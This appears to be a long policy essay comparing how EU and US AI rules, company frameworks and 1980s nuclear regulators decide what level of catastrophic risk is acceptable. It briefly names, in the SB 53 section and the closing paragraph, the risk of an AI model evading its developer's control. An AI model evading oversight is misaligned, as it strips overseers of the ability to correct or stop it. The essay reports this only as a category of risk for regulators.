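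The timing also favours the company. It must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and then has five business days to send the framework to the AI Office. The Office could therefore have as little as a week to study the criteria before release. The full report on the model is due by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company has sent it an interim version with the justification.

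Leaving the first decision to companies can be defended on practical grounds. The chairs assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and a small office approving every model in advance might delay harmless releases while missing dangerous ones. The Code also requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", so a company with much laxer criteria than its competitors would probably struggle to defend them. That requirement would not help if all the companies accepted too much risk.

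### OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical weapons

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law. The document is separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and is the public summary of a fuller version for European regulators. Its definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below the thousands of deaths or injuries in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophe differently because one of them has to meet legal requirements. Lawmakers can evidently change which harms a company counts, at least on paper.

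OpenAI has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:

- **Tier 1:** the model gives minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts.
- **Tier 2:** it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- **Tier 3:** it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment.

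The 2021 baseline is a strength because a rival's release of an unprotected model in 2026 would not make OpenAI's own model count as less helpful to a novice. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is one form of safety margin.

When a model reaches a tier, OpenAI adds safeguards and considers the residual risk, including its scale and probability. If that risk is within "acceptable levels", OpenAI may deploy the model. If not, it needs further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". The public document doesn't give a probability for either phrase, and it doesn't list any tier that would be unacceptable no matter what safeguards OpenAI added.

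Those phrases can cover a wide range of risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people a year try to misuse a Tier 2 model, and that anyone who gets past the safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack. If the safeguards stop 99% of these people, ten get through and the yearly chance of at least one attack is about 1%. If the safeguards stop 90%, a hundred get through and the chance is nearly 10%. A company could describe either result as sufficiently minimised.

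The document does not identify who commented on these tiers. When OpenAI assesses whether a capability could cause severe harm, it takes feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent specialists, the Frontier Model Forum, the American government, the European Commission and other agencies. It "may" also ask experts and other stakeholders to help assess risks or judge whether safeguards are good enough. Judging safeguards is at least close to judging what risk is acceptable, but OpenAI does not commit to asking for this help and does not list the public among those it might consult. Within OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group informs the justification for accepting a risk, and the board of the Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for European purposes.

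The AI Office could object on several grounds. It could ask how OpenAI measures "meaningful" help, since the Code requires measurable tiers, or which safeguards go with Tier 2, which the summary does not specify. It could also ask what residual risk OpenAI had actually accepted. The fuller version may answer some of these questions. The easiest objection would be that OpenAI's public document has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which the Code requires them. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release is a better way to deal with influence campaigns. That may be true, but monitoring doesn't establish in advance how much manipulation would be too much.

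The Future of Life Institute compared company frameworks from 2025 with the Code and found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explained how it defined its thresholds.

### What the AI Office can do about it

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information, obtaining access to a model or ordering a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement begins a year later, in August 2027, for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

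This gives Europe a public authority that can receive a company's reasons for accepting a risk and reject them, which the voluntary frameworks lacked. A rejection would be regulator input on acceptable risk, though it might come after the release. If the Office told a company that a 10% yearly chance of an attack was too high, other companies could infer something about the limit. But they and the public would learn this only if the Office published its reasoning. Companies send the Office their documents in confidence and have to publish only summaries.

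The Office would also need people who can tell a good justification from a bad one. The chairs recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff and paying much more than usual for technical talent. They praised the existing staff but warned that constant deadlines left nobody free to follow developments in frontier AI. An understaffed regulator would probably check only whether a company had followed its procedure, because that is easier than deciding whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

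### Residual risk and the standards committees

The AI Act also applies the idea of acceptable risk to a separate class of products, high-risk AI systems, which include those used to sort job applicants or assess loan applicants. Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to reduce its risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall, but it does not specify who makes that judgement.

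In practice the provider will make the first judgement, with help from technical standards. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The committees writing the standards could set limits themselves or tell each company to set and document its own. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) objects that the tech industry dominates these committees and that they work in private.

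Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at Oxford, argue in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) that the Act's requirements contain hard questions of value. Their objection would apply even to a perfectly balanced committee of experts. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. A statistician can measure the gap but cannot use technical skill to judge whether two percentage points are acceptable. If the committee decides, it settles a public question in a technical discussion that tends to exclude the public.

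Committees can avoid this by writing down only what people already agree on, which Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt found that one major standards body tends to do. They think this only postpones the problem. Where there is no agreement, developers are left to decide, while the public may assume that a certified product is safe. The Code of Practice has a similar weakness, since it gives companies a detailed procedure but lets them choose the level of risk they accept. Laux and colleagues propose that standards require testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with legitimate authority over a particular use can decide what risk is acceptable.

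Supporters of the system can reply that standards committees are more open than this suggests and that public authorities supervise them. EU law requires the standards organisations to encourage consumer groups, trade unions, environmental organisations and small businesses to take part. National standards bodies invite comments on drafts. The Commission checks a finished standard before listing it, and governments or the European Parliament can object.

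The reply answers the charge of secrecy better than it answers the argument about values. A trade union with a seat may still lack the staff to attend years of meetings, and few job applicants will comment on a draft standard for risk management. The Commission's supervision is more valuable because the Commission has public authority. But officials who check only whether a standard is complete and matches their request would leave the experts' value judgements in place. To answer the argument about values, they would have to examine the level of risk that the standard allows and take responsibility for accepting it.

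## American AI laws and who decides what risk is acceptable

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so its states have written the main rules on frontier AI, beginning with California. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Courts might have had to decide whether a company had accepted too much risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a narrower law, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

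### What SB 53 makes companies publish

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company must publish a safety framework explaining how it sets the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it assesses models against them, and what safeguards it applies. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes this as a duty to be more transparent about defining and assessing such thresholds. According to CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks Californian bills, the companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find when they use their models internally.

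The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

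This definition determines which dangers a company must write about, but it doesn't limit how likely those dangers may be. A company whose model could kill more than 50 people may still release it after applying the safeguards in its own framework. One company could accept a 1 in 100 yearly chance of such an incident and another a 1 in 100,000 chance, and both could comply with SB 53.

Publishing a framework does have legal consequences. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer must also publish a justification for any material change, so a large company could no longer drop its thresholds without explanation, as xAI appears to have done in 2025.

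But holding companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose company A promises not to release a model if it estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at more than 1%, while company B promises to "sufficiently minimise" the risk. If both release a model with an estimated risk of 2%, A has broken the law and B probably hasn't, so A would be legally safer using B's wording.

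An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The legislature dropped the requirement. Even under that version, the auditor would have checked only whether a company was following its own safety protocol, not whether the protocol allowed too much risk.

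### How SB 813 lost its standard

California returned to outside checks with two bills that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, deals with independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that have some form of official authorisation to assess AI systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates AI auditors more generally.

As IVOs were originally conceived, government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum chance of serious harm, and private verifiers find good ways to check that companies achieve it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed a similar system called regulatory markets, in which companies would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported SB 813, likewise wrote that California would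 set "desired public-interest outcomes" and that accredited experts would verify whether AI systems achieved them.

It matters that the state sets the acceptable level of risk, because verifiers compete for clients. Suppose one verifier approves models with up to a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and another approves models with up to 3%. A company whose model poses a 2% risk will hire the second. If the first loses enough business, it will be tempted to raise its limit. If the state instead sets a 1% limit for both, they have to compete on the price and quality of their tests.

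SB 813 changed repeatedly on this point. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the versions:

| Version | Who would authorise verifiers | Who would decide what risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | The private body, under a plan the Attorney General approves |
| January 2026 | A state commission | The verifier proposes a definition, and the commission approves or rejects the plan |
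| June 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | The commission, through its standards |
| Enacted, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Nobody is given this task |

The first of these would have let a developer sued over an injury use its model's private certification as a defence. By May 2025 this defence had become only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.

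The January 2026 version removed the protection but addressed acceptable risk most directly. Each organisation applying to be a verifier had to submit a plan with "a proposed definition of acceptable levels of risk", measurable targets and a way to check them. The commission, a public body, could reject the plan but not modify it, so a private organisation would have written the limit.

The June version of SB 813 would have had the commission write standards itself. The commission would have had seven members, including people from AI companies, academia, civil society and accountancy, a representative of workers, and the Attorney General. Its advanced standards would have had to cover whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate", given its purpose, the people affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. This was the closest the bill came to the original idea, although companies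 could still have chosen not to be assessed.

On 24 August, six days before the final votes, McNerney removed both the commission and the language about appropriate risk. An amendment two days later narrowed the definition of an audit. Auditors would no longer assess whether a system met state law's minimum safety requirements, only whether the company had the internal controls it needed to comply. LegiScan's legislative record, *CA SB813* (2026), shows that the Senate approved the amended bill 39 to 0, after passing the January version 31 to 7. The vote counts don't explain why opposition faded, but the final bill imposed much less on the companies whose trade associations had opposed it.

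### What California enacted

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has expert staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It could still have an incentive to report favourably so that a company hires it again.

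Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency considers whether the applicant is competent to measure risk, but the law doesn't require it to consider how much risk the applicant would approve. If an IVO competently estimated that a model had a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be no official limit to compare this with. SB 813 doesn't require the company to hire an IVO. If it does hire one, and someone later sues over harm from the model, a court may treat an audit against a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

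The public has only a small part in this. The agency must consult "as appropriate" with any of nine groups, which include companies, auditors, academics, and consumer, labour and civil society organisations. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law reserves no place for ordinary citizens. The agency then reports the working groups' findings to the legislature and publishes its criteria.

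SB 813 doesn't explicitly require draft criteria to be published for comment. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the summer version of the bill unless legislators amended it, had complained that it was unclear whether the commission's standards would have to go through public notice and comment. Legislative staff suggested tying the standards to the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which would have settled the question. The enacted text doesn't mention that Act, but the Act covers most rules that California agencies make and may apply anyway.

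AB 1405 does refer to the Administrative Procedure Act, so the public should be able to comment on regulations the agency makes under AB 1405. Those regulations would mostly concern how auditors behave. From January 2029, anyone who audits a company's AI controls for compliance with state law must register with the agency. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the client company in the past 12 months. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct through a state website. Auditors give their report to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

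Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. If a standard lets each company choose its acceptable level of risk, the auditor will measure the company against the level it chose.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois and New York have laws with much the same definitions and structure as SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither state sets an acceptable level of risk.

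Illinois SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires the strongest outside check. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that from 2028 large developers must publish and comply with a framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the framework must cover the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they apply. An independent auditor must then examine each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The state's Attorney General and emergency managers can read the audit report, and the developer publishes a summary.

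The Illinois auditor reviews compliance, not the level of risk the company has accepted. Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards once a model gives a novice "substantial" help with making a weapon. The auditor can find that the company skipped a test or ignored its result. But the Californian committee's list of the auditor's required tasks doesn't include judging whether the company should have added safeguards when the help was only moderate.

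New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to disclose a framework but sets no official limit on risk. The version that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act instead follows California's law, which relies on disclosure. California's legislature had also approved a legal test of unreasonable risk before the state enacted that law.

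### The federal approach

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the federal government, published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. It describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Organisations are supposed to determine and document their own, considering the law and the norms of their industry and community. The framework advises them to safely stop developing or deploying a system when its risks are unacceptable, but in practice each organisation decides which risks are unacceptable.

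This definition suits a company risking its own money. It is less suitable when other people bear the risk, because the company's willingness to take a risk is no evidence that they are willing to bear it. NIST consulted widely, receiving about 400 sets of formal comments on its drafts from more than 240 organisations, but the final document still left each user to decide how much risk to accept.

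NIST's centre for AI testing has since asked the public for narrower advice. In 2024, as the AI Safety Institute, it invited comments on draft guidance for preventing the misuse of powerful models. In January 2026, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it asked how to secure AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. Both requests were mainly about finding and reducing danger. Neither was designed to find out how much danger would be tolerable, though respondents could have mentioned it.

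The testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the institute in August 2024 served a similar purpose. They gave government scientists access to new models before and after release to study the dangers and suggest improvements. The institute did not announce a limit on acceptable risk or any power to block a release.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police". None of the reported commitments involves a government view on what risk is acceptable. The outside auditor would presumably check whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

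A draft federal bill would go further. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. These verifiers would assess whether a developer complied with the law and whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. To call a safeguard adequate, a verifier has to decide how much residual risk is tolerable. The committee's summary of the draft doesn't mention a federal limit on this risk, so federally licensed private organisations might make that decision unless CAISI set a limit in its standards for verifiers.

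### Should companies keep the decision?

One argument for letting companies decide the acceptable level of risk is that governments are slow. SB 813 took more than 18 months to pass, and California's criteria for verifiers aren't due until 2028, whereas a company can revise its framework in weeks when a model turns out to have an unexpected ability. This is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of legislation. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued in support of SB 813 that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect, but it concluded that a standing public commission should keep the standards up to date. The acceptable level of risk may not need revising as often as the tests, since aviation's one-in-a-billion figure has remained in use through several generations of aircraft.

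The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven commissioners could know enough to judge technical standards in medicine, finance, transport and the many other fields that use AI. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists. This is a convincing objection to having seven people design every test. It is less convincing as an objection to having them decide what risk is acceptable, because they could ask specialists to estimate the risks and then judge whether they were worth taking. The variety of uses would still make that judgement harder. A tool that finds tumours might justify a risk that a toy wouldn't, so the commission would probably need more than one limit.

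Fixing a standard too early is also dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic supported outside testing but thought it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today", and wanted companies, government and academics to experiment first. A limit that is too strict could keep a useful medical system off the market, and one that is too loose might be worse than none, because a company could claim after an accident that it had met the official standard. A legislature could reduce both dangers by setting a provisional limit and a date to review it. Anthropic has since become less patient, and by June 2026 Amodei wanted government to block or reverse the release of frontier models that fell short of high safety standards.

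TechNet, a trade association, warned that companies would face conflicting rules, since Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes for verifying AI systems. Because companies usually sell the same model nationwide, the strictest state might also in effect set the limit for everyone. People in Texas would then live with a level of risk chosen by Californian politicians they couldn't vote for. This is a valid objection to state limits, but it supports a federal limit better than it supports letting companies decide, because Texans can't vote for OpenAI's managers either.

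The main argument against letting companies decide what risk is acceptable is that a developer keeps the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the risk. Supporters of the present laws can reply that publication restrains companies, because customers, investors and journalists can compare frameworks and embarrass the laxest developer. That could work if the frameworks contained comparable limits, but promises such as "sufficiently minimise" are too vague to rank.

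Audits have the same limitation. A commentator told CIO Dive, a trade publication, that safety auditing works best when there is a standard or defined expectations. California and Illinois are building a profession of AI auditors before anyone has decided what limit on risk those auditors should enforce. This order is defensible because a limit is of little use until someone can check it, and the states could add one later. They could consult the public in the meantime, as the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission did before it adopted safety goals for reactors.

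## How nuclear regulators asked the public how safe is safe enough

The question "how safe is safe enough?" goes back to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. In 1969 he used accident statistics to estimate that people tolerated about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Psychologists later asked people directly in laboratory surveys, and in the 1980s nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain published proposed limits and invited comments.

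### From Three Mile Island to a draft

For decades, American nuclear regulators had avoided the question of how safe was safe enough. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" for the public and left officials to define it. They checked that a reactor's defences could handle the serious accidents they imagined, using pessimistic assumptions. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of its goals, officials did not quantify the remaining risk they were accepting. They had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975.

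In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That May the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommended numerical safety goals. Investigators in two official inquiries later told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. In October 1980 the committee produced a trial set of goals for discussion.

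The committee used coal as one of its benchmarks. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large power station. It proposed rejecting a nuclear plant if accidents were expected to cause more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and set a goal of fewer than two.

Industry groups also made proposals. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death for the person most exposed to a plant. Starr, by then at the electricity companies' research institute, proposed an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, similar to the risks of ordinary life, and a far lower target for designers. He argued that companies would often want more safety than the public did, to protect their investment. But he conceded that the regulator must set rules for features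 that protect the neighbours and not the plant, such as a remote site or a containment building.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held two workshops in 1981, in California and West Virginia. People from industry, public interest groups and universities discussed ethics and economics as well as engineering. At the second workshop, they worked from a draft safety goal. In February 1982, the NRC published a proposed policy for public comment.

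### A thousandth of the risks people already face

The proposal began with two goals in words. Nuclear accidents should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity in other ways. The NRC then proposed two numerical limits for people living near a plant:

- The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
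- The risk of fatal cancer from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

In the 1980s about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The limits therefore work out as follows:

Prompt death: 5/10,000 × 0.1% = 1 in 2 million a year

Fatal cancer: 2/1,000 × 0.1% = 1 in 500,000 a year

Over five years, about 1,000 of every 100,000 people living near a plant die of cancer from other causes, and the cancer limit allows an average of one extra death. Nobody could find that extra death in the medical records, so the NRC can check the limit only by calculation.

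The NRC thought 0.1% was low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it. It could have tested this prediction by surveying a plant's neighbours. The NRC also said that a larger added risk would not necessarily be significant, so a less strict limit might also be acceptable.

### What three versions changed

After receiving comments, the NRC published a revised policy in 1983 for a two-year trial. It adopted the final version in August 1986, four and a half years after the draft and seven years after its advisers first recommended numerical goals.

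| | Draft, 1982 | Trial version, 1983 | Final policy, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on added risk of death | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| People counted for the cancer limit | Within 50 miles | Within 50 miles | Within 10 miles |
| Risk to society "as low as reasonably achievable" | Included | Dropped | Not restored |
| Large-scale core melt | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Same | No numerical limit |
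| Value of avoiding one person-rem of radiation | $1,000 | $1,000, mainly for plants that miss a goal | No figure |
| Large release of radioactive material | No limit | No limit | Less than 1 in a million per reactor per year, as a guideline for staff to examine |

The 1983 changes made the policy less demanding for operators. Under the draft, an improvement that prevented a radiation dose of one rem to each of 2,000 people (a total of 2,000 person-rem) would have justified spending up to $2 million, even at a plant that already met the numerical limits. Under the trial version, once a plant met all the goals, the NRC would not look for further cost-effective improvements.

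The industry's trade association wanted to limit the cost test to changes at plants that already had a permit or licence, and the NRC moved in that direction. But the NRC kept the value at $1,000 per person-rem, ten times what the association had proposed. The NRC attributes the 1983 revision to comments from the expert committee, the industry and the public, so it is hard to tell whether the public's comments changed anything.

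The 10-mile radius came out of the trial. A group of senior NRC staff recommended it, and the expert committee agreed. Averaging the risk over 10 miles instead of 50 can make the limit much stricter. Suppose that people are spread evenly around a plant and that all the added risk falls within 10 miles. The 50-mile circle covers 25 times the area, so the average risk across it is 25 times smaller. Under the 50-mile average, a plant could meet the 0.1% limit while raising the risk of fatal cancer by 2.5% for people within 10 miles.

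The guideline on large releases also followed a recommendation from the expert committee. The 0.1% limits, which expressed acceptable risk most directly, remained through every round and changed less than the rest of the policy.

### Goals that don't decide licences

During the trial period, the NRC did not use the goals to license plants, and nobody could litigate them in its hearings. The final policy let the NRC consider the goals in a licensing decision, but not base the decision on them alone. A plant still had to comply with the ordinary regulations, and the goals helped the NRC judge whether those regulations were strict enough for plants in general.

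In June 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", according to NRC (1998). But that month they also decided risk estimates were still too uncertain for numerical goals to serve as licensing standards. A sample of plants appeared to be safer than the limits on deaths required. The regulations may have been stricter than necessary, or the NRC may have chosen limits that the industry could already meet.

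Travers (2001), the NRC's executive director, explained in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy mattered most when the NRC considered ordering improvements to existing plants. If an improvement goes beyond adequate protection, the NRC must show that it would increase safety substantially and justify its cost. Under guidelines from 1995, cutting the yearly chance of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 clearly counts as substantial. The goals therefore helped determine when the NRC could require improvements, as well as how safe a plant should be.

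The NRC's policy set a 1 in a million guideline for a "large release" but did not precisely define the term. Its staff tried several definitions and found that the guideline would be far stricter than the limits on deaths it was supposed to support. They gave up in 1993 and instead used limits on core damage and containment failure, which they could calculate more easily.

### A British inspector asks for public opinion

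In Britain, the question arose at a planning inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield heard arguments from January 1983 to March 1985, according to Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*. In his report, he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear sites, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". As a first step, he wanted a document that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to.

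HSE acknowledged that this was a new attitude. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), it recalled that many experts thought risk figures too uncertain and too difficult for most people. Others said that people only wanted to believe there was no risk, and that discussing it would provoke objections about things that didn't really bother them. HSE replied that many people were bothered. It wrote the document for the general public and explained, for instance, that a 1 in a million chance is like picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar.

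The government told Parliament in December 1987 that a discussion document was coming, according to Hansard (1987), the official record of debates. HSE published it on 4 February 1988 (Hansard, 1988), and a minister told MPs in March that comments were due by 6 May (Hansard). Twenty-four organisations and individuals responded, and the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, also took advice from its expert committee on nuclear safety. On 26 July, less than six months after the document was published, the Commission's chairman set out its response in a letter to ministers (Hansard).

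The Commission received 24 responses, which is very few for a question about what risk a country should live with. The OECD received 45 when it asked about thresholds for AI. But the Commission published all the comments it received, so outsiders could compare them with what it did next, whereas the EU's AI Office kept the detailed answers on its draft Code of Practice confidential. HSE dates the publication of the Commission's comments to November 1988, while a minister quoted in Hansard (1989) gave 9 January.

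### What Britain would tolerate

HSE distinguished tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of a benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and expect further reductions where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". For example, a family might tolerate living near a chemical works that employs half the town, but still expect the owner to replace an old valve. In HSE's terms, the highest risk an authority will allow is the limit of what is tolerable, and an acceptable risk is much lower.

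The 1992 paper has four main levels:

| Yearly chance of death | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any substantial group of workers should face for a large part of their working lives |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable, provided precautions continue |

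HSE based the workers' limit on the risks that workers already faced. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced a risk higher than 1 in 1,000. HSE reasoned that the public's limit should be at least ten times stricter, and noted that this limit happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. It did not derive the factor of ten from any survey of the public.

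The American figure of 1 in 500,000 is fifty times lower than the British 1 in 10,000, but the two serve different purposes, so the American approach is not necessarily stricter. The American figures are goals for the average person in a defined area, while the British limit applies to any member of the public and marks the point where a risk becomes intolerable. Below that point, ALARP still calls for reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whereas the NRC's 1983 version put no equivalent pressure on a plant that met its goals.

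### What Hinkley Point changed

Michael Barnes, a barrister, soon examined the British limits in an inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, where HSE gave evidence on tolerable risk, according to Hansard (1989). Barnes broadly accepted HSE's account but suggested two stricter numbers.

For the public, Barnes proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted this as its benchmark for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for large plants in any industry. It explained that Barnes had been describing the risk at which he could find this one station acceptable. HSE also thought that 1 in 100,000 was "broadly achievable and measurable" for a new station, so the stricter figure would probably cost the industry little.

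Barnes proposed an average risk of 1 in 5,000 for workers. HSE declined to make this a regulatory limit because an average depends on who is counted. If 100 workers each face a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 900 office staff face none, the average is 1 in 10,000. That meets Barnes's figure even though the 100 workers face the highest risk HSE would tolerate.

The clearest change to a number therefore came from an inspector who had to reach a view on a real power station. After hearing evidence, he gave a figure, and HSE had to explain in print which part of it to accept. A person who sends in a comment has much less influence over a regulator.

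HSE also changed how it treated large accidents. In 1988 it had concluded that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. With 20 reactors, that allows each one a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000. By 1992 HSE thought it impossible to set such a limit for designs that didn't exist yet, and preferred to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant. This is easier to enforce, but if every plant is allowed the same risk, the national total doubles when the number of plants doubles. Limiting that total therefore also requires a decision about how many plants to build.

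HSE said that Parliament and the public, not regulators, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. But it did use the limits in its own regulation. HSE explains that its inspectors used a set of assessment principles to judge whether a station's safety case was adequate, and it revised those principles to fit the tolerability paper. By 1992 it was increasingly applying the same approach to other major industrial risks.

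In 2001, after another consultation, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to the other risks HSE regulated. It kept the limits of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. It also proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. California's AI law and Anthropic's draft bill also use a figure of 50 people, but they don't set a probability limit.

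### Does the comparison with AI hold?

One objection to copying nuclear regulators is that they could calculate the risk, whereas estimates of AI risk are far rougher. Engineers know from other plants how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail. They can map the sequences of failures that would lead to a radioactive release, estimate the chance of each and add them up. If the public chose a limit for AI risk, regulators might not be able to check whether it was being met.

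Nuclear regulators put their limits out for comment while their own risk estimates were still very uncertain. When the American expert committee proposed its goals in 1980, the method for calculating reactor risk was five years old. The committee expected large uncertainties and significant differences between independent estimates of the same risk. In 1988 HSE put the yearly chance of an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million, then widened this to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for factors it couldn't quantify. The 0.1% limits didn't depend on these calculations, because the NRC needed only statistics on how Americans died to set them.

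This reply shows that a regulator can ask what risk is acceptable before anyone can measure the risk well, but not that the regulator could enforce the answer. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A reactor with estimates from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 meets the limit even at the highest estimate. But if estimates for an AI model run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the regulator can't use the limit to decide whether to allow its release. The NRC dealt with uncertainty by using its goals to judge its rules as a whole and keeping engineering requirements for individual plants. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would first need a set of requirements whose effect on risk someone could estimate.

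Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem for the comparison. They are the part of nuclear risk that most resembles AI risk, but the NRC didn't offer the public a number for them. It left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks, and said only that it would keep them very low. Many AI thresholds concern this kind of danger, such as a terrorist using a model to make a weapon. A model that evaded its developer's control would also be more like a saboteur than an equipment failure.

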